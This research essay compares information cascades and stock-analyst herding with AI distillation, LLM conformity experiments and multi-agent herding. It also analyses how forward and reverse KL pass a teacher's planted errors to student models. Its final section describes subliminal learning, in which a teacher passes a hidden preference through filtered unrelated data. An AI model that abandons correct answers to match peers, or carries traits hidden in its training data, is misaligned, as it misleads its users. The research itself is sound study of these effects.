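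A student model that starts from random weights and learns only from a teacher has no private signal to suppress. The Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers did have some, from their own pretraining. If the new training overwrote something they had right, the loss would resemble the loss in a cascade, although the training would not have weighed the student's evidence against the teacher's. A larger loss may occur before training starts, if a developer who can cheaply collect a teacher's answers decides not to hire experts or gather new data. This is close to the version of cascade theory in which signals are costly and people stop acquiring them. The comparison applies only where developers distil instead of gathering data, and many do both.

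The theory also assumes that farmers who have not seen each other's choices provide independent evidence, which makes their agreement informative. Common causes violate this assumption. Agreement between two AI models that share training data may be much less informative, even if neither copied the other. Researchers can test where errors come from by training otherwise identical student models on different teachers and checking whose mistakes each student repeats.

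The analogy fails most clearly on fragility. A published trial reaches the next farmer before he decides, but publishing a correction does not change a model's weights. A product that searches the web can use the correction if the search finds it and the model uses it in its answer. Otherwise, someone has to retrain the model or add an instruction. How far a repair spreads depends on how the systems were derived. The maker of an upstream model can fix twenty apps at once if they all send their users' questions to that model. But if twenty developers have trained student models on its old answers, each student keeps the error until its own developer acts, so the error can remain after the upstream model is fixed.

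### Forms of derivation that do resemble cascades

The fashion leader is the closest match to distillation from a single teacher. The followers all copy one well-informed source and ignore their own evidence, so the group is right exactly as often as its leader. The comparison fits the result of near-perfect copying, but not how that result comes about. It also explains why copying may benefit each developer, since a strong teacher will usually know more than a small firm could find out alone.

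A sequence of models can meet the conditions for a cascade more fully if each developer has some data of its own but also trains on the final answers of earlier models. Suppose two early models give the same wrong date for a treaty, and people post those answers online without any source. A third developer's data include one archive document with the right date. If the wrong date appears much more often in the training text, the third model will probably repeat it. Its answers also go online, and a fourth developer finds what look like three sources. As in a cascade, the correct date was available but never reached the people who relied on the models.

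This kind of sequence could be harder to break than a cascade among rational people. The millionth farmer knows that most of the plantings he sees add no information, so his confidence stays at 75.3%. Training algorithms don't discount copies this way. Unless the developer filters out repeated claims, the model is trained on each one, and its confidence is likely to grow with the number of copies. Developers can limit this by checking answers before training on them, as DeepSeek did for most of R1's reasoning examples. Each check works like a new public signal, but only on questions where somebody can establish the right answer.

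AI agents that see one another's answers can meet the conditions for an information cascade without any training. An agent is a model that carries out a task over several steps, and companies increasingly run several together. Each agent may have read different documents and may see only the others' conclusions. Because agents take in this information as they work, a new fact can also change their answers.

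### Herding experiments with language models

In the Federal Reserve paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Hansen and Lee had four language models play a trading game that 32 financial professionals had played in an earlier study. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. An asset was worth either 0 or 100, and each trader saw the current price, the history of trades and a private signal that was right 70% of the time.

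In one version of the game, the price already reflected everything that earlier trades revealed, so traders always did best by following their signals. The professionals did so in 45.7% of decisions and the models in 61.0% on average, ranging from 37.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97.7% for Llama 3. The models made the same trade regardless of their signal in 9.4% of decisions, compared with 19.0% for the professionals, and in all of those cases they traded against the market's direction.

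In the other version, the market maker, who set the price, was unsure whether earlier traders had any information, so the price adjusted too slowly and following the crowd could be profitable. In a later presentation under the same title, Hansen and Lee (2026) compared the professionals with the same models before and after adding guidance on how to maximise profit.

| Decision when herding can pay | Professionals | Models | Models with guidance |
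|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the signal | 50.9% | 97.4% | 18.7% |
| Follow one signal, make no trade on the other | 20.1% | 2.6% | 21.9% |
| Make the same trade whatever the signal | 12.0% | 0% | 59.5% |
| Make no trade whatever the signal | 16.5% | 0% | 0% |

The models acted independently mostly because they failed to use the evidence. In one round the price stood at 62 after four purchases, one sale and one round with no trade. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored this history and calculated that the asset's expected value was 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one. The correct values were 96 and 83, so it should have bought either way. With guidance, the models followed the crowd in 47.4% of decisions, always when it was profitable to do so. The result therefore reflects how these models handled a particular prompt more than a fixed aversion to herding. Labels could also mislead them. When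 red stood for good news and green for bad, they followed their signals in only 50.8% of decisions and traded against them in 25.0%.

Liu, in a discussion of *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, asked what would count as private information for an AI trader, since almost everything it knows is public. The game gives each agent a separate signal, so it can test whether agents ignore independent evidence but not whether they have any in real markets. A thousand traders using one model could all misread the same central bank statement without looking at each other's trades. Hansen and Lee explicitly leave this kind of monoculture aside. *Machine Spirits* (2026) suggests that earlier findings that AI agents calm markets may reflect how little the agents varied.

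Another experiment, closer to the original cascade model, found that language models can overvalue other people's choices. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) gave nine models one private clue and the decisions of one to three advisers, then estimated how much weight they put on each. A weight of 1 would be correct. In a legal task where every clue and adviser was right 55% of the time, the models weighted the advisers' decisions above 1.55 and their own clue at 0.81. In medical and investment tasks with accuracies of 66.7% and 70%, they gave too little weight to both. The researchers attribute the difference to uncertainty, but each accuracy level was paired with a different scenario, so the legal setting itself might have made the models more deferential. The advisers' decisions were also fixed in advance, so no cascade could develop.

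Conformity studies give the model no private clue and instead test whether it will abandon an answer it already has. They follow Solomon Asch, who found in 1951 that people agreed with a unanimous group's obviously wrong judgement of a line's length 32% of the time.

- *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) tested 23 open-weight models. Told that several other models all disagreed with them, they gave up a correct answer on 22.8% of multiple-choice questions and 71.0% of questions that required recalling a fact.
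- *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found a conformity rate of 10.4% among the six models that could solve its tasks reliably. Each of the twelve models in the study tended to conform most on the tasks that were hardest for the others.
- *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found that wrong answers from peers were better at misleading a model that had been right than correct answers were at rescuing one that had been wrong.

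Deferring to others on hard questions is reasonable, because their answers should count for more when one's own evidence is weak. The asymmetry in the last study is more worrying, because a model that is right should usually have better grounds for its answer than one that is wrong. If the models weighed the evidence soundly, they would show the opposite pattern.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) argues that some of this herding is an artefact of the experiments. Leading models recognised the classic set-up when researchers told them how many peers had chosen each option, and may have conformed for that reason. When agents took part in a round-table discussion instead, the effect shrank considerably and sometimes vanished. This is a good reason not to treat the reported rates as fixed. But many real systems do paste other agents' answers into a model's prompt, so the artificial set-up is close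 to how those systems are normally used.

Discussion doesn't always prevent herding. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes seven closely connected agents debating a claim about whether spiders approach people. Four began with the right answer, none of them more than 63% confident. By the third round the group had agreed on the wrong answer, and one agent had gone from 63% confidence in the right answer to 80% confidence in the wrong one. In a rational cascade, extra followers would not have raised anyone's confidence. This is a single illustrative case, so it doesn't show how often this happens. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that groups of agents can swing between herding and collective wisdom, and that agents do not necessarily use everything their neighbours tell them.

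The largest of these experiments let cascades develop from the agents' own choices. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) adapted Music Lab, a study in which people chose among unfamiliar songs in several separate online markets. They created 168,480 agents from 13 models. Each agent picked four of 48 new songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. In some groups, the agents saw how many recommendations each song already had. Each model had 16 such groups, which had no contact with each other and started with every song at zero recommendations.

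Recommendations in these groups moved away from what the same model chose without seeing any counts, and the groups moved in different directions. For all 13 models, when the songs were also listed in order of popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its independent appeal did. Cascade theory predicts this dependence on early choices, and shared training data alone would not produce it. By a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, the shift from independent choices was on average four times as large as among people in the original study, or nine times when songs appeared in random order. The comparison is rough because the people listened to music and the agents read lyrics. The choices were matters of taste, so the experiment measured herding rather than error.

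Hashemi and colleagues found less herding in models with higher scores on a general capability index. When songs were listed by popularity, GPT-5 shifted about as far as people did, while Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, shifted more than eight times as far.

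## What studies of stock analysts show about herding

Stock analysts provide evidence about herding in real work, whereas laboratory experiments ask people and language models to decide from an artificial signal. Analysts work for brokerages and investment banks, and publish forecasts of companies' earnings per share along with recommendations to buy, hold or sell the shares. Several analysts often cover the same company, and they read the same accounts and can see each other's published work. Databases record the date of every forecast, and the company later announces its actual earnings. Researchers can therefore check whether analysts moved towards the consensus (the average of the forecasts already published) and whether the evidence justified the move.

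Herding can make individual forecasts more accurate while making the consensus less accurate. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* tracked users and ran randomised experiments on Estimize, a website where finance professionals, students and others forecast earnings. Users who viewed more public information gave less weight to their own private information. Their individual forecasts improved, but the consensus got worse because it left out useful private information. Drake, Moon and Warren, in *Classifying Forecasts*, sorted analysts' revisions into five types, including herding, contrarian and independent ones. The consensus was more accurate when it combined a greater variety of types.

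### Herding to protect a reputation

Unlike people in an information cascade, who care only about being right, analysts also care whether clients and employers think they are good at their jobs. Reveley, Shanaev and colleagues (2023), in *Analyst herding*, trace the study of this motive to a 1990 model by Scharfstein and Stein. In the model, being wrong with others harms a person's reputation less than being wrong alone, because skilled people tend to read the evidence alike and so make the same mistake when it is misleading, while unskilled people make mistakes at random.

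Suppose that half of all analysts are skilled and that clients can't tell which. Skilled analysts all reach the same view, which is right 80% of the time. Unskilled analysts guess separately and are right half the time. If two analysts report honestly, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the second one is skilled:

| Outcome | Chance that the second analyst is skilled |
|---|---|
| Both right | 65% |
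| Only the second right | 53% |
| Both wrong | 46% |
| Only the second wrong | 13% |

Now suppose the second analyst's evidence contradicts what the first has published. The two analysts are equally likely to be right, so copying the first would not make the second more accurate. If she reports honestly, clients will on average put her chance of being skilled at 33%. If she copies the first analyst and clients believe she reached the view herself, the average is 56%.

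In a 1994 model by Trueman, low-ability analysts publish forecasts close to earlier ones so that clients mistake them for high-ability analysts. In *Do Analysts Herd?* (2007), Jegadeesh and Kim contrast this with models that predict the opposite. Prendergast and Stole argued in 1996 that newcomers exaggerate their differences from others to appear talented. Ottaviani and Sørensen showed in 2006 that a winner-take-all contest has a similar effect, because a forecaster who agrees with everyone else has little chance of winning.

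Analysts' careers provide some evidence for the reputational theory. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts and, even when accuracy was the same, over bold forecasts (those far from the consensus). Inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus, published later and revised more often. Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, found that analysts with more experience, better records or larger employers were more likely to make bold forecasts, while those who followed many industries were less likely to. A 2026 paper, *Changes to the Work Environment and Analyst Herding Behavior*, reports that analysts herd strongly after changing jobs, with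 no significant effect on their accuracy overall.

Staying close to the consensus is not proof of herding, however. An analyst who knows little beyond what is public should stay close to it. Chen and Jiang (2005), in *Analysts’ Weighting of Private and Public Information*, write the most accurate forecast as

best forecast = h × own estimate + (1 − h) × consensus

where h is the precision of the analyst's own estimate divided by the combined precision of that estimate and the consensus. Suppose the consensus is $2.00 a share and two analysts each arrive at $2.20 from their own research. One analyst's research is as precise as the consensus, so h is 0.5 and her best forecast is $2.10, but she herds and publishes $2.06. The other's is a quarter as precise, so h is 0.2 and he honestly publishes $2.04. The analyst who herds ends up further from the consensus than the one who does not. Chen and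 Jiang found that abler analysts did depart further from the consensus, although the correlation was only 0.18. Inexperienced analysts may therefore keep close to it partly because they have less information of their own. That would not explain why they were more likely to lose their jobs for leaving it.

### Recommendations and the consensus

*Herding among security analysts* (Welch, 2000) found that an analyst's buy or sell recommendation influenced those of the next two analysts. Welch traced this influence to short-lived information in the latest revisions, so analysts may have been learning from one another's news. The overall consensus also influenced analysts, which was harder to justify. If they followed it because it was well informed, it should have influenced them more when it correctly predicted later share prices, but it did not. The consensus also had more influence when markets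 were doing well, which Welch thought could make rising markets more fragile. He acknowledged that he couldn't see the information analysts were receiving, so he couldn't tell whether they had copied one another or reacted to the same news.

Jegadeesh and Kim used share prices to try to separate the two explanations. An analyst who wants to stay with the crowd will leave it only for a strong reason, so investors who know this should react more when a recommendation moves away from the consensus. If analysts use only their own new information, the position of the consensus should not affect how investors react. The study covered 49,255 one-step revisions made between 1993 and 2005 on a scale from 1 (strong sell) to 5 (strong buy).

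On the day of a revision, the share price moved an average of 2.05% in the direction of the change, plus 0.75 percentage points for each step the new recommendation was beyond the consensus. An upgrade from hold to buy would raise the price by about 2.8% if the consensus was hold, but by only 1.3% if the consensus was strong buy. The effect of distance from the consensus was larger for downgrades, which suggests that analysts are especially reluctant to be alone in giving bad news. It was also larger for analysts at the 20 biggest brokerages, whereas Clement and Tse had found that analysts at large employers were bolder. The effect did not vary with analysts' experience.

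The extra reaction neither grew nor faded significantly over the next six months. Investors seem to have allowed for herding immediately, so Jegadeesh and Kim doubt that it destabilises prices. Their method relies on investors judging analysts' motives correctly. A revision towards the consensus might also move the price less because the analyst is catching up with old news. The results were similar when Jegadeesh and Kim kept only revisions made at least five days after any other analyst's, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

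### The overshoot test

Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, devised a test that compares forecasts with outcomes. Suppose the consensus is $2.00 and an analyst privately believes that earnings are equally likely to be above or below $2.10. If she publishes $2.10, her forecast will be too high half the time. If she herds and publishes $2.06, it will be too high less than half the time, because earnings may also fall between $2.06 and $2.10. If she exaggerates and publishes $2.15, it will be too high more than half the time. The same reasoning applies in reverse to forecasts below the consensus. Allayioti and Garratt, in *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, give the resulting statistic, which is the average of two shares:

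S = ½ × (share of above-consensus forecasts that are too high + share of below-consensus forecasts that are too low)

An S of 0.5 indicates unbiased forecasts, a lower value indicates herding, and a higher value indicates exaggeration, which economists call anti-herding. General optimism makes high forecasts too high more often but low forecasts too low less often, so averaging the two shares largely cancels its effect. An unexpected shock to a whole industry cancels in much the same way. Information that all the analysts share does not distort the test, because each analyst's honest forecast already reflects it.

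Bernhardt and colleagues found that analysts' forecasts tended to overshoot the consensus in the direction of their private information, rather than herd. Chen and Jiang applied a closely related measure to 1.37 million quarterly forecasts from 1985 to 2001. Forecasts above the consensus were too high 67.4% of the time, while forecasts below it were too low only 41.2% of the time. These average to an S of 0.54, which indicates modest exaggeration. Across all forecasts, the share that overshot was only 50.6%, because most forecasts were below the consensus.

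The gap between 67.4% and 41.2% suggests that analysts exaggerated good news and played down bad news. Chen and Jiang also found that for every 10 cents a forecast stood above the consensus, its average error rose by 7.5 cents. Optimism that raised every forecast by the same amount could produce the gap, but not this rise in error. Analysts favoured good news more strongly when their employer had underwriting business with the company. Hong and Kubik, in *Analyzing the Analysts*, found that analysts who were more optimistic than the consensus had better career prospects than equally accurate colleagues.

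### Why the question remains disputed

*Do Financial Analysts Herd?* (2023) reached the opposite conclusion by studying mergers between brokerages. It builds on a forecasting game that Kim and Shim analysed in 2019, in which adding forecasters brings forecasts closer together if forecasters gain by being close to one another, and spreads them further apart if they gain by standing out. Mergers change the number of analysts who cover a company for reasons largely unrelated to the company. The resulting changes in the spread of forecasts gave strong evidence of an incentive to herd, especially for companies that few analysts covered to begin with. This inference is weaker if mergers also change how much analysts want to conform. Reveley and colleagues cite two other studies in which herding increased after mergers reduced competition.

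Reveley and colleagues found herding in more than 85,000 target prices, which are analysts' predictions of a share's price a year ahead, for British companies from 2008 to 2020. They had only the average target for each share and the number of analysts behind it. They mainly tested whether the error of the average shrinks with the number of analysts as quickly as it would if the analysts' errors were independent. The effective number of sources is based on the same reasoning, so the test detects correlated error from any cause. They controlled for several other explanations and concluded that the herding was real, but a market crash that nobody foresaw would also make a whole group of analysts wrong in the same direction.

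*Do macro-forecasters herd?* (Clements, 2018) shows that common tests can indicate herding among forecasters who ignore one another, if their forecasts differ because some contain random errors or rely on old information. Suppose two forecasters see the same evidence for earnings of $2.00, but arithmetic errors lead one to publish $2.10 and the other $1.90. Each forecast will overshoot in its own direction more than half the time, so the overshoot test will classify both forecasters as exaggerating. When they correct the errors, both will move towards the consensus, which will count as herding in a test based on revisions. Clements found no support for herding in American forecasts of inflation and output from 1981 to 2013.

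Allayioti and Garratt obtained such contradictory results from a single set of currency forecasts running to 2024. A test based on revisions indicated herding in 86% of cases when it used the current consensus, but in 44% when it used an older consensus that forecasters would certainly have seen. A test based on forecast errors indicated herding in 18% of cases, anti-herding in 31% and neither in 51%. They concluded that differing views, noise and overreaction explained the data better than herding.

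The studies may disagree partly because they examined different tasks. A recommendation has only five levels and no official right answer, so an analyst can follow others with little risk of being proved wrong, but an earnings forecast can be checked to the cent. Analysts could therefore herd in their recommendations, as Jegadeesh and Kim found, and exaggerate in their earnings forecasts, as Bernhardt and colleagues found. That would not settle the dispute over earnings forecasts, where the merger evidence and the overshoot test still support opposite conclusions.

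### Analysts and investors who use AI

Recent studies do not show that analysts converge when they use AI, and one suggests the opposite. In *Beyond Automation*, Shanthikumar and Yoo found that investment banks' spending on AI was associated with bolder and better earnings forecasts, particularly where private information mattered more. They attribute this to AI speeding up work on public documents, which leaves analysts more time to gather their own information. Analysts at these banks also took part in more earnings calls and covered new companies and industries. *AI-powered Analysts* also reports more accurate forecasts at brokerages that use more AI, partly because AI reduces the effects of optimism and fatigue. If some analysts had been more optimistic than others, removing that bias would bring their forecasts closer together without any imitation.

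In *Generative AI for Analysts*, Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2025) studied how analysts' reports changed after the data company FactSet added an AI assistant to its platform in December 2023. The share of reports that cited FactSet rose from about 25% to nearly 50% by the end of 2024. Reports linked to the platform drew on 26% more sources, but their earnings forecasts became less accurate relative to others. The decline was concentrated among analysts who were short of time, such as those covering many companies. A machine-learning model given the same information showed no such decline, which suggests that the analysts had more material than they could digest. Xue and colleagues tracked citations of FactSet rather than use of the assistant, and they did not test whether the reports became more alike. Growing reliance on one platform could lead analysts to make the same errors in the future, but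 it isn't evidence that they have already done so.

The clearest sign of convergence comes from amateur investors. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) compared American share trading during 21 ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 with trading at the same times on the five previous trading days. Trading by amateur investors fell by 5.6% during the outages, so some of them were evidently using ChatGPT to trade. Share prices also moved together less. A single market-wide factor explained 17.0% of the variation in five-minute returns in normal periods and 11.4% during outages. The paper attributes the difference to many people receiving similar answers from one system, which can happen without investors watching one another. This explanation is an inference, because the data don't include the investors' questions or ChatGPT's replies.

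More uniform coverage can still be better than no coverage. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The AI Content Problem* describes a study of about 76,000 articles on the investment website Seeking Alpha. AI-assisted articles prompted less trading than human ones, which suggests that readers learned less from them. But at the height of AI use, the share of companies with any coverage rose from roughly 40% to 47%, and many of the newly covered companies were small and previously neglected.

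### Applying the evidence to derived models

The analyst studies show why similar outputs are weak evidence of copying, even apart from shared training data. A poorly informed analyst should stay close to the consensus, and a small student model with little information beyond what it learned from its teacher should likewise stay close to the teacher. A useful test therefore has to check whether a model departs from its upstream model by less than its own information would justify.

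The analyst studies also suggest that incentives decide whether forecasters herd or exaggerate. In Jegadeesh and Kim's model, analysts' pay rises when they are right and changes by

−δ × (new recommendation − consensus)²

A positive δ penalises distance from the consensus and leads to herding, while a negative δ rewards it and leads to exaggeration. A model's training objective works similarly. Distillation on a teacher's answers alone penalises distance from the teacher and gives no separate reward for correct answers. Reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers rewards correct answers and needs no such penalty. A developer who combines the two methods in effect chooses how much weight to give the teacher's answers.

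Investors could discount for herding among analysts because they could see the consensus and the date of every recommendation, and had money at stake. But they may not have done so fully. Olsen (1996), in *Implications of Herding Behavior for Earnings Estimation, Risk Assessment, and Stock Returns*, argued that herding narrows the spread of forecasts and that investors mistake the narrower spread for lower risk. Someone who consults three chatbots usually has less information than those investors had, because the chatbots' lineage is seldom public.

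The overshoot test could be adapted to measure how strongly a teacher model pulls its student's answers toward its own, though this is a proposal and not an established method. Researchers would choose numerical questions whose answers became known only after both models' training had ended, such as next month's inflation rate. They would ask each model for the value that the outcome is equally likely to be above or below. The teacher's answer would replace the consensus, and an S below 0.5 would suggest that the student's answers stay too close to the teacher's.

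Probability forecasts for yes-or-no questions need a different calculation, because a forecast of 70% is always below a "yes" and above a "no". Here researchers could adapt the regression that Allayioti and Garratt used for forecast errors, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0:

outcome − student's forecast = a + b × (student's forecast − teacher's forecast)

If the student uses its information well, b is 0. Suppose the teacher's forecast is 60%, the student's information justifies 80%, and the student's forecast is 70%. Over many such questions, the event happens 80% of the time. Outcomes then exceed the student's forecasts by 10 points on average, and those forecasts exceed the teacher's by 10 points, so b is 1. A positive b indicates that the student herds towards the teacher, and a negative b indicates that it exaggerates its difference from the teacher.

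Noise would lower b and raise S, so a student that was both noisy and too close to its teacher might appear unbiased. Researchers could reduce the noise by asking each question several times and averaging the answers. They could also run the test on otherwise identical students with different teachers. If a teacher does keep its student too close, b should be higher for the student's own teacher than for the other teacher.

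The test would need about 800 independent questions to have an 80% chance of distinguishing an S of 0.45 from 0.5 at the usual 5% significance level. It would need more if single events, such as an election, decided several answers at once. The method also works only where the two models disagree, so it would measure nothing if a student matched its teacher on every question, even if they shared many mistakes.

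## Which mistakes a distilled model takes from its teacher

After distillation, a student model may make one of its teacher's errors almost as often as the teacher does and another not at all, even if the teacher makes both equally often. Much of the difference comes from the training objective and from how the student behaved before distillation.

### What the training rewards

The simplest method is to train the student to imitate the teacher's written answers. The loss is the average of −log S(v) over the tokens the teacher wrote, where S(v) is the probability the student gives to token v. If the teacher ends a list one item too early in a fifth of its answers, a fifth of the training examples contain that mistake, and the loss penalises a student that never makes it.

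In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers. At every position, the teacher supplies its probabilities for the next token, and the algorithm moves the student's probabilities towards them. The student therefore gets guidance in situations it actually reaches, including after its own mistakes. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) reports that the developers of Gemini and Qwen use this method in post-training.

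The usual measure of the distance between the two sets of probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which has two directions. With T(v) for the teacher's probability, and a sum over every token v,

forward KL = Σ T(v) × log [T(v) / S(v)]

reverse KL = Σ S(v) × log [S(v) / T(v)]

Forward and reverse KL are both zero only when the student matches the teacher exactly, but they weight the differences between the two models differently. Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it heavily penalises a student that rarely produces something the teacher often writes. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's own probability, so a token the student almost never picks hardly counts. Training a student to imitate the teacher's text works like forward KL, because averaged over many answers its loss differs from forward KL only by a constant.

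Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, work out how hard each objective pushes on a single choice between a right and a wrong continuation. Suppose the teacher goes wrong with probability q and the student with probability p. The log-odds of p are log [p / (1 − p)]. At a learning rate of η, one visit to the choice changes the student's log-odds by

forward KL: 2η × (q − p)

reverse KL: 2η × p(1 − p) × (log-odds of q − log-odds of p)

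When p is tiny, the factor p(1 − p) makes the reverse-KL push tiny too, no matter how often the teacher errs. The table shows the push for a teacher that errs 20% of the time, with η = 1.

| Student's error rate at the start | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | 0.399 | 0.008 |
| 1% | 0.380 | 0.064 |
| 3% | 0.340 | 0.122 |
| 10% | 0.200 | 0.146 |

Forward KL pushes almost 50 times as hard as reverse KL in the top row, but only 1.4 times as hard in the bottom row. Neither objective distinguishes errors from skills, and both reach their minimum when the student errs exactly as often as the teacher. The formulas therefore predict that reverse KL will pass on a rare error slowly rather than block it permanently.

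### A rare error planted in the teacher

Li and colleagues tested the prediction by planting an error in the teachers. Each model received eight items, such as products that matched a shopping query, and had to list a score for each. The researchers fine-tuned the teachers on examples in which about a fifth of the lists stopped after the seventh item. They trained each student for 42 steps of 128 prompts, with the same starting weights, prompts and learning rate under both objectives. The teachers stopped early in 19% to 22% of their answers, while the students did so in at most one answer in 808.

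| Student and teacher | Teacher's error rate | Rise with forward KL (points) | Rise with reverse KL (points) | Rise with text imitation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B from 4B | 19.4% | 13.4 | under 0.05 | 19.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B from Llama 3.1 8B | 21.8% | 19.6 | 0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B from 9B | 22.0% | 19.7 | under 0.05 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3.5 2B from 9B | 22.0% | 16.4 | 0 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3.5 4B from 9B | 22.0% | 14.8 | −0.1 | 22.6 |
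| Olmo 3 7B from Olmo 3.1 32B | 20.8% | 23.4 | 0 | 20.0 |

The reverse-KL students did move closer to their teachers in the scores they gave, but their decisions to stop early barely changed. The contrast also held for a teacher that repeated an item and for two kinds of error in database queries. When a teacher stopped early in 78% of its answers, forward KL raised the student's rate of early stopping by 62.8 percentage points, while reverse KL still did not raise it.

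The last column comes from a longer training run with a different starting point. In a matched run of 42 steps on Qwen3, imitating text raised the error rate by 10.1 points, so imitation also passed on an error that reverse KL did not. A firm that can collect a rival's answers but not its probabilities would naturally use imitation, so this column is the most relevant to the distillation campaigns that Anthropic alleges.

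To check the explanation, the researchers changed only the size of the training signal at the point where the list should continue. When they gave reverse KL the larger signal that forward KL has there, the error passed to both the Qwen3 and Llama students. Giving forward KL the smaller signal roughly halved the transfer on Qwen3 and stopped it on Llama. Reverse KL's protection has a narrow margin, since tripling its own signal at that point raised the error by 7.2 points on Qwen3.

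Students sometimes made mistakes in the same situations as their teacher, but not the same mistakes. One teacher replaced the seventh item's code with a particular invented code, ten tokens long, in 18.5% of its answers. A student trained with forward KL gave an invented code in 12.3% of its answers, but never the teacher's. Another teacher added a fixed sentence after some database queries, and its forward-KL students learned to keep writing after the query but wrote something else. Such pairs of models fail on the same questions but give different wrong answers, so correlating their right-or-wrong scores would detect the inheritance, while measuring how often they agree when both are wrong could miss it.

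### When reverse KL passes the error on

With longer training, over 210 steps, 3 of 8 Qwen3 runs acquired the early stop and ended with error rates of 17% to 20%, close to the teacher's, while the other five stayed at or below one error in 800 answers. On the same task, 2 of 8 Olmo runs and 1 of 24 Llama runs acquired it. The formula doesn't account for this all-or-nothing pattern. It predicts that none of the Qwen3 runs would acquire the error in that time, and the measured changes did not depend on p as it implies. The formula is better at explaining which objective passes on the error than how fast students acquire it.

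A student that already makes a mistake occasionally is much less protected against learning it from its teacher. When the Qwen3 student started with an error rate of 0.11%, reverse KL raised the rate by 11.7 percentage points within 42 steps, compared with only 1.0 point when it started at 0.05%. For the larger Qwen3.5 4B student, the threshold starting rate was between 0.09% and 0.33%. The planted error was unusual because the student almost never made it before distillation. Many real mistakes are plausible, such as a common misconception or a date that is off by a year, and a student may well already make them more than once in a thousand answers.

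Developers can also lose the protection by combining objectives. A loss made of 95% reverse KL and 5% forward KL raised the error rate by 9.6 points. A student can also pick up a rare error while learning a common habit from its teacher. One student often ran past the end of the list. Training it on a teacher with a planted early-stopping error fixed the overrun but added 9.0 points of early stopping. A teacher without the planted error fixed the overrun equally well without adding any early stopping.

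The delay may not apply to ordinary habits of writing. In a mathematics experiment with about 57 times the training budget, Li and colleagues tracked phrases that the teacher used and the student had never produced in 1,024 sampled answers. By the end, the student had closed 97% of the gap for the median phrase. Most of these phrases combined words that the student already used, so it may have been more likely to produce them at the start than the samples suggested.

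Standard tests can miss an inherited error. Developers often test models with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. A student that stops early 20% of the time still assigns the correct continuation a higher probability, so on Qwen3 the greedy answers stayed almost perfect while sampled answers contained the error at the teacher's rate. Greedy tests did show some damage on Llama and Olmo. A study of shared errors that records only each model's most probable answer could miss inherited errors in the same way, even though people usually receive sampled answers.

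### Facts, skills and confidence

The same difference between the objectives affects what a student learns correctly. Tang and Yang separated facts from skills by inventing both. The facts were entries in 25 tables that assigned a random answer to every pair of digits, so no student could infer a missing entry. The skill was to carry out a calculation with several branches, keep the intermediate results and combine them in the right order. The students could initially reproduce 20 of the tables and do calculations in a single chain. One teacher could also reproduce the other five tables, and another could also do calculations with branches.

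Students distilled with reverse KL learned the teacher's skill but missed most of its facts. Averaged over four models, they solved 79.1% of branching calculations with structures they had never seen, compared with 0.7% for students of a teacher without the skill. They scored 13.1% on single lookups in the new tables. Switching to forward KL raised the lookup score from 11.0% to 54.1% for Qwen3 4B and from 33.0% to 94.1% for Gemma 2 2B.

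A test with real questions suggested the same pattern. After reverse-KL distillation from a teacher that correctly answered 84.6% of 809 questions about recent events, the student's score on those questions fell from 11.3% to 9.6%. Distillation from a mathematics teacher raised the student's score on 201 competition problems from 17.4% to 23.9%. That is a gain of only 13 problems, and distillation from the recent-events teacher also produced a gain of four, so the synthetic results are stronger evidence.

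Tang and Yang did not plant false facts, but training has no separate mechanism for learning them. A student trained with reverse KL would probably pick up few of its teacher's false beliefs on matters where the student had no prior leaning. It would also keep many factual errors from its own pretraining that the teacher could have corrected, so it would make more errors, and they would be more independent of the teacher's. If faulty methods of reasoning pass from teacher to student the way sound ones do, they might spread more easily than false facts.

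Distillation can also make a student too confident. Suppose a teacher dates a treaty to 1912 in 60% of its answers and to 1913 in the rest. A developer who keeps one answer per question gives the student a single date, and repeated training on it pushes the student's probability for that date towards 100%. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (Zhan, Jing and colleagues, 2026) lists overconfident false statements among the results of failed distillation.

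They also checked whether the on-policy objective favoured a student's correct or incorrect answers to each question, and found that teachers judge these answers unreliably. The objective favoured the wrong answer on 21.7% of questions in the best case, with a Gemma 3 27B teacher on a mathematics test. In the worst case, with a Qwen3 32B teacher on a general-knowledge test, it did so on 65.6%, compared with 59.7% for the 8B model of the same family. The score is summed over all the tokens in an answer, so some of these preferences may reflect length more than content. But a teacher can still pass on mistakes that it never wrote itself, by steering students towards their own wrong answers.

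### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Even after a teacher's mistakes are filtered out of its answers, the student may learn other things from them. Cloud and colleagues found that a teacher that likes a particular animal can pass on that preference through data that never mentions the animal, which they called subliminal learning (described in Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*). The teacher wrote sequences of numbers, the researchers filtered them, and a student trained on them became more likely to name that animal as its favourite.

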